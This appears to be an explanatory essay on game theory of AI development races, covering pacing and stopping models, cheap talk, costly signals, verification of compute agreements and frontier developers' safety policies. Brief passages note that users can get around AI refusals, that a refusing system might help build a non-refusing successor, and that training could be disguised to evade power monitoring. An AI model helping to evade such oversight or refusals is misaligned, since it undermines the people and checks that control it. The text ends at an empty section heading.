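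Suppose that safety advances at half the speed of racing, α is 2, β is 1 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, which are the values in one of Fudenberg and Koh's figures. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the hazard is 0.7 at any distance above the threshold. If two firms start level at the threshold and each had to fix its speed for good, these would be their total profits, as multiples of the current rate:

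| Who races | A firm's discounted profit |
|---|---|
| Only this firm | 0.455 |
| Neither; both keep pace with safety | 0.400 |
| Both | 0.370 |
| Only the rival | 0.270 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. But if each firm can see the other's speed and will race as soon as the other does, neither can get the 0.455 payoff from racing alone. Speeding up would lower a firm's payoff from 0.400 to 0.370, so it does better to keep to the safe pace.

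Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, a firm always goes at full speed. Under pacing, two level firms race up to the threshold and then advance exactly as fast as safety does. If one is ahead, the firm behind races to catch up while the leader chooses the best point to wait for it. If both are only a little above the threshold, they pause, but if they are far above it, they race, because a long wait would sacrifice too much growth and leave them in danger. Two firms that have already gone too far may therefore be unable to return to pacing.

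Whether these strategies are equilibria depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual hazard.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; firms can't sustain pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

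When the hazard is low, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so the game resembles deadlock. The firms count a disaster only as lost profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else. When the hazard is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, because the leader avoids some danger while the rival catches up.

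In the middle range, the effect of one firm's restraint depends entirely on the rival's strategy. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead of its rival slows to the safe pace. If the rival follows the pacing strategy, it catches up and then slows down too. If the rival always races, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. A leader certain that its rival would never slow down therefore has no reason to do so itself, though the difference is small: the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races from the start.

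Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1.0 to 0.2, because a firm that keeps pace with safety then gives up little speed. Safety research therefore reduces the temptation to race as well as the danger. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can still be an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

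### When progress is hidden

These firms see each other's capabilities immediately, but real companies work on models for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.7, firms can sustain pacing if each sees the other's work within about 0.2 units of time. A firm that raced in secret for that long would gain a lead that permanently raised its profits by about 10%, compared with racing level with its rival. If the hazard is 0.9, the delay can be as long as about 0.6 units, enough for a lead that raises profits by about 36%. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, no delay is long enough to make cheating worthwhile. Below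 the lower cutoff, firms can't sustain pacing however quickly they see each other's work.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit by committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps to an outside evaluator like METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. This would shorten the delay without requiring either firm to slow its releases. But joint racing remains an equilibrium however long or short the delay, so openness makes restraint possible but does not ensure it.

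### Stopping for good

A developer's restraint may influence others more if the developer can't reverse it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, and can never restart once they do. The paper mentions that Demis Hassabis, asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, replied, "I think so." The model shows when such conditional willingness is enough.

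In this model, danger comes only from the more advanced firm's progress, not from using the technology. If both firms stop advancing it, they keep earning profits from what they have built and face no further risk.

Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Past some point, a firm would not want to advance even if its rival stayed where it was, because the extra profit isn't worth the extra danger. A firm that stops at that point can be sure its rival will stop too. Neither gains by continuing, so in every equilibrium both have stopped by then. This is a strong answer to the argument that others will build anyway, since each firm continues only because the other does.

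The firms may still stop much too late. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. If the firms share the market equally whatever their capabilities, they stop after running a 22% risk of disaster. If a more capable firm takes a moderately larger share, they run a risk of between 44% and 78% before stopping, depending on the equilibrium. Being able to see a rival stop prevents an endless race, but firms still gain from getting ahead before then.

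Now suppose news of a stop arrives after a random delay. A firm that stops first will fall behind until its rival learns of the stop, and a disaster may still happen in the meantime. If the average delay is too long, neither firm has a reason to stop first, and both may race until a disaster happens.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which two firms are racing and a disaster would strike after one unit of time on average if neither stopped. Each firm's payoff would be 10 if both stopped immediately, about 1.2 if they never stopped, and about 0.7 if one stopped and the other never found out. Stopping first is worthwhile if the news takes less than 15 units of time on average to reach the rival. With a delay that long, the rival has only about a 6% chance of hearing the news before a disaster, but the payoff from both stopping is large enough to make up for the low odds.

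When news travels faster, the firms do eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second can advance a little further before the news reaches it. Economists call this a war of attrition, because each side waits for the other to give in while the wait hurts both. Faster news shortens the wait, since the firm that holds out has less time to build an advantage. As the news delay shrinks towards zero, so does the distance the firms travel beyond the point where they would have stopped with perfect information.

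### Doubts about whether a rival will ever stop

A firm may also worry that its rival will keep racing no matter what it learns. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this by supposing that each firm is either rational or of a "crazy" type that never stops. With the same payoffs and an average delay of two units of time, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Outcome |
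|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or never stop |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms can stop at once and will probably stop eventually |

If two rational firms each think there is an even chance that the other is rational, the probability that they never stop is at most about 4%. They need little trust because an endless race is certain to end in disaster and a joint stop is worth eight times as much. They would need more if the payoffs were less extreme.

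Faster news can make restraint harder. Suppose each firm thinks the other has only an 8% chance of being rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, two rational firms can still stop together at an agreed moment. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each would rather wait to see whether the other has stopped, since they now lose less by waiting. But neither trusts the other enough to stop first, so both keep racing. Stopping first in the hope that the other follows becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

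These results depend on a stop being permanent, because the reasoning that makes both firms stop no longer works if they can resume. Fudenberg and Koh say that threats to resume could then sustain a longer race or persuade both firms to stop earlier. In their later model, where firms can pause and restart freely, a pacing firm's threat to race again deters its rival from racing. A company that announces a six-week delay is much closer to that model, since it gives up very little permanently.

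*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that a second racing firm adds nothing to the danger. If a second firm does add danger, then one firm stopping makes the race safer for the other. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this could encourage the remaining firm to race for longer. A developer worried about its effect on the race therefore has to consider that this response could cancel some of the benefit of its restraint.

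Existing systems might also remain dangerous after development ends. A firm deciding whether to stop would then consider only how much further development would add to that danger. If the danger were severe but no longer growing, both firms might continue because stopping would make them no safer.

### What should rivals be able to see?

Openness mostly helps in these models, but it can increase the danger in an earlier one, the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, safety precautions reduce a team's performance, the team that performs best after this reduction always wins, and the danger depends on how careful the winner is. When the teams are hostile enough to each other, the risk rises as they learn more about one another's capabilities, because two teams that discover they are nearly level can each see that a small cut in safety might decide the race.

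Emery, Park and Trager (2022) found that this result depends on how decisive a small lead is. Their paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is an early draft of work published in a journal in 2024. They replace the assumption that the best performer always wins with one in which better performance only improves the odds of winning. They then compare cases where capabilities are public, where each developer knows only its own, and where no one knows any developer's capabilities.

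Publishing capabilities has two effects in the model. Developers who learn they are close compete harder and cut corners, while developers who learn they are far apart have less reason to compete. The harmful effect is larger only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. When a lead is only moderately decisive, public information is often safer than private information, because most developers can see that cutting corners would gain them little. Someone who thinks a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive therefore has more reason to worry about publishing capabilities than someone who expects luck to partly decide a close contest.

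Emery and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner's system can cause harm. The more safety depends on the losing developer, the more dangerous the race becomes, for two reasons. Losers tend to be weaker developers that cut more corners to keep up. And when safety depends on everyone's effort, each developer is tempted to rely on others to be careful.

Openness can be dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model and beneficial in Fudenberg and Koh's because rivals use the information differently. Armstrong's teams each choose their level of safety once. Learning that the race is close changes what a team gains by cutting corners, but the team can't respond to what its rival then does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so a firm that speeds up or fails to stop can expect a response. The same test score could have both effects, because from it a company could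 learn both that it is nearly level with its rival and whether the rival has kept to an agreed pace.

An evaluator inside both companies might be able to report whether each was keeping within an agreed limit without revealing how close they were in development. If one broke the limit, the other would find out in time to respond, but neither would know whether a small cut in safety would put it ahead. The report would be less useful if the limit depended on the companies' relative positions.

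### How people behaved in a laboratory race

Whether people respond to each other's restraint is partly an empirical question. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

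*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compares language models with the same human participants, sets out the payoffs in full. In each round, two players who both chose Safe earned 1 each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split it. But the winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% multiplied by the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe. A player who finished behind always kept its earnings from the rounds.

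Unsafe players risked only their own winnings, whereas a catastrophe from advanced AI would also harm developers that had refrained. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to a competitor's speed, but not how they would respond to a competitor that endangered them.

A race lasted nine rounds on average. If each player made the same choice throughout, these would be the expected payoffs:

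| Who chooses Unsafe | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Only this player | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Only the other player | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The game looks like deadlock when the maximum risk is 10% and like a stag hunt when it is 60% or 90%. But players could also choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice would carry only a 10% risk and be worth about 99, compared with 59 for staying Safe. This is the same temptation as in Polborn's model, where a small extra risk brings a decisive advantage.

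Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A separate test of each person's willingness to take risks also did not predict how they would play.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions made by 338 people from the second round onwards. The clearest was that people responded to their opponent's last move. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high, other things being equal. Pham and colleagues analysed the human data with a different statistical method and also found that the opponent's last move was the most useful predictor, with 48% of the total weight. People who chose Unsafe first were also more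 likely to choose it later.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being further ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, but this is partly because Unsafe choices helped them win.

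Fernández Domingos and Han tried to explain the behaviour with a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. Pham and colleagues report that, at the model's standard settings, the share of Unsafe choices falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. The participants showed no such fall. The model fits their choices only when it includes a lot of random behaviour, so it does little to explain why people responded to each other as they did.

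The response to an opponent's last move is some evidence that restraint can encourage restraint. But the researchers found it after their original predictions failed, and they did not assign the opponents' moves at random, so they need a new experiment to confirm it. The effect is also modest. If a rival AI developer responded as strongly, the illustrative threshold for refraining at a 20% risk would fall from 44% to about 39%. The response might be stronger if the players shared the risk, because each would then have a reason to want the other to be careful.

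## Can a promise to stop be believed?

Two developers in a stag hunt agree that the best outcome is for neither to build, so it seems they could reach it by talking. Each could promise not to build, and each would want to keep its promise if it believed the other's. Economists call such promises cheap talk because they aren't binding and making them doesn't directly change either developer's payoffs.

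### Why an insincere developer makes the same promise

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that cheap talk may achieve nothing even when both players want the same outcome. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reproduces his example. Each player chooses A, the safe option, or B, the cooperative one. The first number in each cell is the left player's payoff.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
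|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **Plays B** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

This is a stag hunt, but a player who intends to play A gets 8 if the other plays B and only 7 if the other plays A, so even that player has a reason to promise B. Aumann concluded that an agreement to play B "conveys no information about what the players will do".

The illustrative AI payoffs meet the same condition. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a developer that builds gets −1.0 if its rival refrains and −1.8 if its rival also builds. It does better when its rival refrains because it is then sure to finish first. For any risk p, the difference is 1 − p. So a developer that intends to build always gains by persuading its rival to refrain, and the easiest way to try is to promise to refrain itself.

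Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will refrain, which is below the 44% it needs. If the rival would make the promise whatever it intended, hearing the promise leaves the chance at 30%. But if a rival that intended to build would make the promise only half the time, the chance rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or about 46%, and the developer should refrain. A promise can therefore be useful even if some insincere developers would make it.

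The economist Joseph Farrell thought that Aumann's argument depended on when the speaker decides what to do. Someone who has already chosen A will say B anyway. But someone who speaks before choosing, and expects to be believed, does best by keeping the promise, which yields 9 rather than 8. In the AI example, a developer whose promise has persuaded its rival to refrain gets 0 by keeping it and −1.0 by breaking it.

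### What happened when people could talk

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested Aumann's argument with 160 people at the University of Manchester. It used two stag hunts in which players got 1,000 points each if both cooperated, and a player who cooperated alone got nothing. In the first game, playing safe earned 800 points whatever the other player did, so a player who intended to play safe had nothing to gain by lying. In the second, playing safe earned 900 points if the other player cooperated and 700 otherwise, as Aumann's argument requires.

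Each person played ten rounds, with a different partner each time. In half the sessions, both players first announced by computer what they intended to do.

| | No reason to lie | Reason to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, without announcements | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperated, with announcements | 70% | 18.5% |
| Both kept an agreement to cooperate | 93% | 25% |

Talk helped a little in the second game, but it also raised the share of rounds in which one player cooperated and the other played safe, from 27% to 47%. For AI developers, that would mean more cases in which one stops and the other builds.

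Charness found that talk worked much better. He studied 252 people in Barcelona, almost all students, who also played ten rounds. When he allowed messages, only one player in each pair sent one, marking on paper which option he or she intended to play. One version of the game used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten.

| Charness's condition | Senders who promised to cooperate | Both players cooperated |
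|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 2% |

A dislike of lying cannot fully explain these results, because senders in the prisoner's dilemma kept only 7 of their 71 promises to cooperate. In the stag hunt, a sender who expected the other player to believe the message did best by keeping to it, and most receivers seem to have counted on that. Aumann's argument shows that players can reasonably ignore a promise, but they can also reasonably believe it if they expect others to.

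The order of choice and message also mattered, as Farrell had suggested. When senders had to choose before writing their message, two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, two soon almost stopped cooperating, and two remained mixed. Rivals rarely know whether a company announced its intentions before or after making its decision.

Charness also ran the Manchester game in which players had a reason to lie, but with one-way written messages. Both players cooperated 84% of the time, so the payoffs cannot explain the difference between the two experiments. The difference may come from using paper instead of computers, from having one message instead of two, or from what students in each place expected of each other, but Charness could not tell which.

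### What the experiments leave out

The students could see everyone's payoffs, so they knew whether they were in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. AI developers don't know each other's payoffs. A rival that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% has a reason to keep its promise if the other developer refrains, but one that puts it at 5% does not. The same promise was worth a great deal in Charness's stag hunt and almost nothing in his prisoner's dilemma, so a developer has to judge how dangerous its rival thinks AI is before trusting the rival's promise.

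The students also had little to lose. They earned about $10 on average and could recover from misplaced trust in the next round, whereas a developer that trusts the wrong rival may lose the race for good. Each student acted on a promise within minutes, but a company or government might have to keep one for years, even after the leaders who made the promise have left.

In some ways, though, developers are better placed to cooperate than the students. In Aumann's game, a player should cooperate only if at least 87.5% sure that the other will. A developer that puts the risk at 20% needs to be only 44% sure, although one that puts it at 12% needs to be 81% sure. Developers also know whom they are dealing with and have reputations to protect.

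### Paying to be believed

A developer can make its promise more believable by backing it with a costly signal, an action that someone without the claimed intention would be unwilling to take. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds that a government might use. It can tie its hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters will punish it for breaking. Or it can sink costs by spending money it can't recover, for example on mobilising troops. In the paper's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

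Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of costly signal by distinguishing when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the sender does later. In his experiments, all four kinds could make a threat or promise more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies these four types to a future in which the United States has much more powerful AI than anyone else. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had earlier suggested ways to use the types in AI, including the testing facilities and chip accounting in this table.

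| Type of cost | When the developer pays | Possible use in a promise not to build |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if it built |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on facilities for testing AI |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Years of accounting for how it uses its chips |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them by keeping its promise | A deposit with a third party, which it loses if it builds |

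The illustrative payoffs show how large a sunk cost would have to be to make a promise believable. Suppose the rival would refrain if it believed the promise, and otherwise both would build. A developer that puts the risk at 20% would then get 0 instead of −1.8 by being believed, so it would spend up to 1.8 to make its promise believable. A developer that puts the risk at 5% and secretly intends to build would get 0.50 instead of −0.45, so it would spend only up to 0.95. If a developer spends 1.2 that it cannot recover, its rival can therefore tell that it puts the risk at 20% rather than 5%.

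This way of communicating requires a large sacrifice, because winning the race is worth only 1 on the same scale. It also fails if the insincere developer values winning much more. If winning were worth 3 to the developer that puts the risk at 5%, it would give up as much as 1.9 for the chance to build alone, which is more than the sincere developer would give up.

A penalty for building can be smaller. The developer that puts the risk at 5% gains 0.50 by building when its rival refrains, so a penalty of 0.6 is enough to make it refrain. If the rival built, the developer would still do better to build and incur the penalty, for a payoff of −1.05 instead of −1.40. The penalty therefore turns the developer's prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. It works even if the rival learns nothing about what the developer originally wanted, and a developer that keeps its promise incurs no penalty.

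But someone must be willing to impose the penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited. A company's investors might likewise welcome a broken promise that put the company ahead. A deposit avoids this problem if the third party holding it can impose the penalty without the voters' or investors' approval.

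### When power or intentions change

Patell and Guest study a promise about how AI would be used rather than whether it would be built. They ask how the United States could reassure other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. Without such reassurance, an adversary might start a war to stop the United States from getting the technology.

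Sunk costs cannot make a promise believable in this model. If avoiding war is worth c to the United States, a government that wants only peace will accept a cost of up to c to be believed. A government that plans to dominate others later would also gain V by dominating them, so it will accept up to c + V. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the peaceful one. This argument does not fully apply to an AI race, where a sincere developer can be willing to accept a larger cost than an insincere one because it is more afraid of catastrophe.

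Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to making such a promise believable. One is the power shift problem. Once powerful AI has made a state far richer, a penalty that seems enormous today may be trivial to that state, and others may no longer be able to impose it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack both the host country and its own adversary at once.

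The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that intentions can change. An election can bring in a more aggressive government, or the same leaders may become more aggressive once they have more power. In the model, an adversary that trusts the current government will still go to war if the chance of such a change is greater than the harm of war divided by the harm of being dominated. If war is a tenth as bad as domination, the adversary will go to war when that chance is above 10%.

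The power shift problem is less serious for a promise not to build advanced AI, because a developer that keeps the promise never gains the power that would let it ignore a penalty. But the problem returns if a developer can finish building the AI before anyone notices.

The type shift problem applies here almost unchanged. Suppose a developer is 60% sure that its rival currently intends to refrain, but thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival with that intention will change its mind. The chance that the rival refrains is then 42%, just below the 44% needed at a 20% risk. A promise to wait a year may be more believable than a promise to wait ten, because fewer things can change in a year.

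A state could also make its promise impossible to break, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. This is very hard for a state that already has powerful AI. It might train its systems to refuse to help attack other countries, but users can often get around refusals, and a system that refuses might still help design a successor that doesn't. A state that has not yet built such AI could more easily give up or disable the chips it would need, although it could later buy or make replacements.

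### "We stop if you stop"

A developer that promises to refrain whatever happens risks leaving the race to its rival. A conditional pledge avoids this, since the developer has to stop only if its rival does. By making such a pledge, the developer also claims to be in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to stop if the other does.

But a developer gives up nothing by making this pledge while its rival is still building, so an insincere developer can make it in the hope that the rival will stop first. Refusing to make the pledge may be more informative, since it suggests that the developer would build even if its rival stopped, or that it does not trust anyone to check compliance.

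Two sincere conditional pledges can also leave both developers building:

| What happens | Has A kept its pledge? | Has B kept its pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | Yes | Yes |
| Only A stops | Yes | No |
| Only B stops | No | Yes |
| Neither stops | Yes | Yes |

If two parties each pledge to stop only if the other stops, both can continue without breaking their pledges, because the condition for stopping is never met. Each can truthfully say it is waiting for the other.

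One developer could stop first. At a 20% risk, it should do so if it thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to follow, provided that the rival would otherwise keep building. So a rival's conditional pledge can be worth acting on even if it is probably insincere. The developer that stops first still loses 0.8 if the rival doesn't follow.

Naming a date would help, because neither developer would have to stop first. For example, both could agree to stop on 1 March if both had signed by the end of February. If a law or contract enforced the agreement, signing would also be safe, because a developer that signed alone would not have to stop. Even two developers that put the risk at 5%, and so face a prisoner's dilemma, should sign such an enforceable agreement.

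A pledge to stop is harder to word when there are more developers. If it takes effect only when every developer in the world stops, one small company can block it. If it names only the leading companies, a developer it leaves out might catch up while they wait.

The developers also have to agree on what counts as stopping. A company might stop training larger models but keep improving existing ones, or stop releasing models but keep training them in secret. Rivals can easily check a pledge that covers only releases, but they may learn little from it about the company's progress. To check a pledge that covers training, they need some way to see inside the company's data centres.

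Monitoring can also go wrong when nobody is cheating. Suppose two developers have stopped, and each will resume as soon as its monitoring indicates that the other has. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, they have only about a 29% chance of getting through a year without one. They would do better to agree that any alarm must be followed by an inspection before either resumes, as long as the inspection is quick enough to catch a real breach.

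### What verification would have to show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes two tasks for inspectors. They would have to confirm that a state's declared large-scale computing produced the models and outputs the state claims, and that these follow the rules. They would also have to confirm that the state was doing no undeclared large-scale computing, in known or hidden data centres. A promise not to build depends mainly on the second task, which is harder because inspectors have to show that something is absent.

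Inspectors could start by counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that they could exclude data centres with too few chips, or the wrong kind, for a large training run. But developers are getting better at spreading training across several sites, so many small data centres that inspectors had excluded could together carry out such a run.

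Switching off the remaining chips would be the simplest proof, but people may depend on AI services that run on them. Inspectors would therefore need to distinguish training a new model from inference, which means running a finished one for users.

Electricity use can help show whether a data centre is training AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, across ten types of model. Power use alone is less informative, because a climate simulation can look much like AI training. The 95% figure comes from data centres where nobody was trying to hide anything, and researchers have not systematically tested how far accuracy would fall if someone disguised training as other work.

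*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a harder case, where a developer hides training within work it has declared as inference. It finds that a power meter outside the chips can detect synchronous training, in which many chips work in step and produce regular patterns in power use. This doesn't establish that a meter could detect training redesigned to avoid those patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes a similar approach using the electric current supplied to the chips.

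Another option is to inspect the data moving in and out of an AI cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records this traffic so that both sides can later check it against what the owner declared. The design is still an outline, and it does not address whether the declared work is allowed.

Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent methods:

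- security features built into the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

States could start using whistleblowers and interviews fairly soon, but these methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around the chip-based methods and the separate monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress on them.

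Even imperfect checks can discourage cheating. Suppose both developers have stopped, and either will resume if it catches the other building early enough to rejoin the race on equal terms. A developer that puts the risk at 5% gets 0.50 if it cheats successfully and −0.45 if its rival catches it, so it should keep its promise if the chance of detection is above 53%. Three independent methods, each with a 30% chance of detecting a violation, would together have a 66% chance. But a developer that puts the risk at 1% would cheat unless the chance of detection was above 91%, and even six such methods would reach only 88%.

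False alarms limit how sensitive the checks can be. If a test wrongly flagged 5% of honest workloads as training, inspectors who examined 1,000 of them would have to investigate 50 false alarms without exposing the models and code that companies and governments want to keep secret. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it.

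Even good checks on computing would not cover everything a developer might do during a pause. The methods that Baker and colleagues discuss are for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, but researchers could still use smaller experiments to find more efficient ways to train a model. A developer could therefore keep a promise not to run large training jobs and still be further ahead when the pause ended. Its rivals would have to decide beforehand whether they could accept that.

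## Do developers' stated reasons match what they do?

When an AI company says its rivals leave it no choice but to build advanced AI, it implies that it would stop if they did. Its rivals have never all stopped, so outsiders have to judge this claim by what the company has done so far. That record is evidence only if a company that wants to win would have acted differently from one that would rather stop.

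### How words and motives come apart

A company that would build advanced AI whatever its rivals did can still claim that they force it to. This sounds better than ambition to employees, regulators and the public, and nobody can refute it while every company is building. The claim can be tested if a rival pauses or the company gains a comfortable lead. A company that meant what it said should then slow down rather than try to get further ahead. Support for a binding law is weaker evidence. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would keep building if its rivals stopped, but it would still gain from a law that held everyone back, so lobbying for one suggests only that the company prefers general restraint to a race.

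A developer that would gladly stop may still sound determined to win because it fears that rivals will exploit any sign of hesitation, or that investors and customers will leave. Its quiet actions are then better evidence of its intentions than its speeches. For example, a government might promise to beat its adversary while paying engineers to work out how inspectors could count chips. It would have little use for that work unless it thought it might one day sign an agreement.

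Even a sincere leader may not be free to act on their stated reasons. Investors can demand growth, engineers can leave for a company that moves faster, and a government can refuse to let competitors coordinate. OpenAI's founders tried to guard against pressure from investors by founding it as a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which defends nonprofit control of the company, quotes Altman in 2017: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". It also quotes Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, as saying that the goal was for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to be the one to build it.

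OpenAI later decided that the best way to make AI safe was to release products widely, so that people could get used to the technology and expose its flaws. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes this change and quotes Jan Leike, a departing head of safety research, who complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". We can't tell from this whether OpenAI's leaders had changed their minds or had come to depend on the money. Decisions that a leader can make alone would help show which, as would any attempt to loosen the financial constraint, for example by warning investors in advance that safety will cost them revenue.

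### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Most developers treat a rival's progress as a reason to hurry. If OpenAI kept its promise, there would instead be one fewer developer competing when AGI was close.

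OpenAI gave up nothing by making the promise in 2018, and it alone decides whether a rival qualifies. It still competes with all its rivals. To say the condition isn't met, OpenAI would have to claim either that no rival is close to AGI or that the closest one isn't careful enough. Both claims have become harder to defend, because OpenAI itself aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and Altman has publicly agreed with Anthropic's chief executive about the need for caution.

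In their later safety policies, the companies set out which safeguards they will have in place before their models reach specified levels of danger. Each policy gives the company some flexibility to respond to what rivals do.

| Policy | Main promise | Where rivals come in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, before February 2026 | To pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities | A narrow exception if another developer was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards |
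| The same policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | To publish safety plans and risk reports | No pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | To have safeguards in place before releasing high-risk systems | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases such a system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 version | To apply security and deployment measures at set capability levels | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |

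OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and announce the adjustment publicly, so outsiders would at least learn that it had used the exception. The wording may change. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the company was planning a revision.

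Together, these clauses mean that one careless developer could lead several careful ones to loosen their rules. Fear spreads the same way in a stag hunt, but here the companies have written the reaction into their policies. The clauses aren't necessarily insincere, since a developer in a stag hunt should make its restraint depend on its rivals, but a developer that never meant to hold back would want the same wording.

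The change in Anthropic's policy is the most informative because we can compare two versions. Semafor's report at the time, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), described the new condition about a lead. The condition makes some sense in theory. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, pausing can be the best choice for a state that is well ahead, even when its rival races, but may not be for a state that is level with its rival. However, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they all waited for a significant lead before pausing, none would pause in a close race, when they are most tempted to cut corners.

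A rival could have relied on Anthropic's original pledge, made in September 2023, for less than two and a half years. Anthropic may have lost confidence that others would follow, or it may have found that keeping the pledge would soon require sacrifices. Either way, it dropped the pledge before the pledge had ever stopped it from training a model. The change also affects how to interpret the delay Anthropic announced later that year, because its policy by then no longer required it to pause regardless of what competitors did.

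### From July to September 2026

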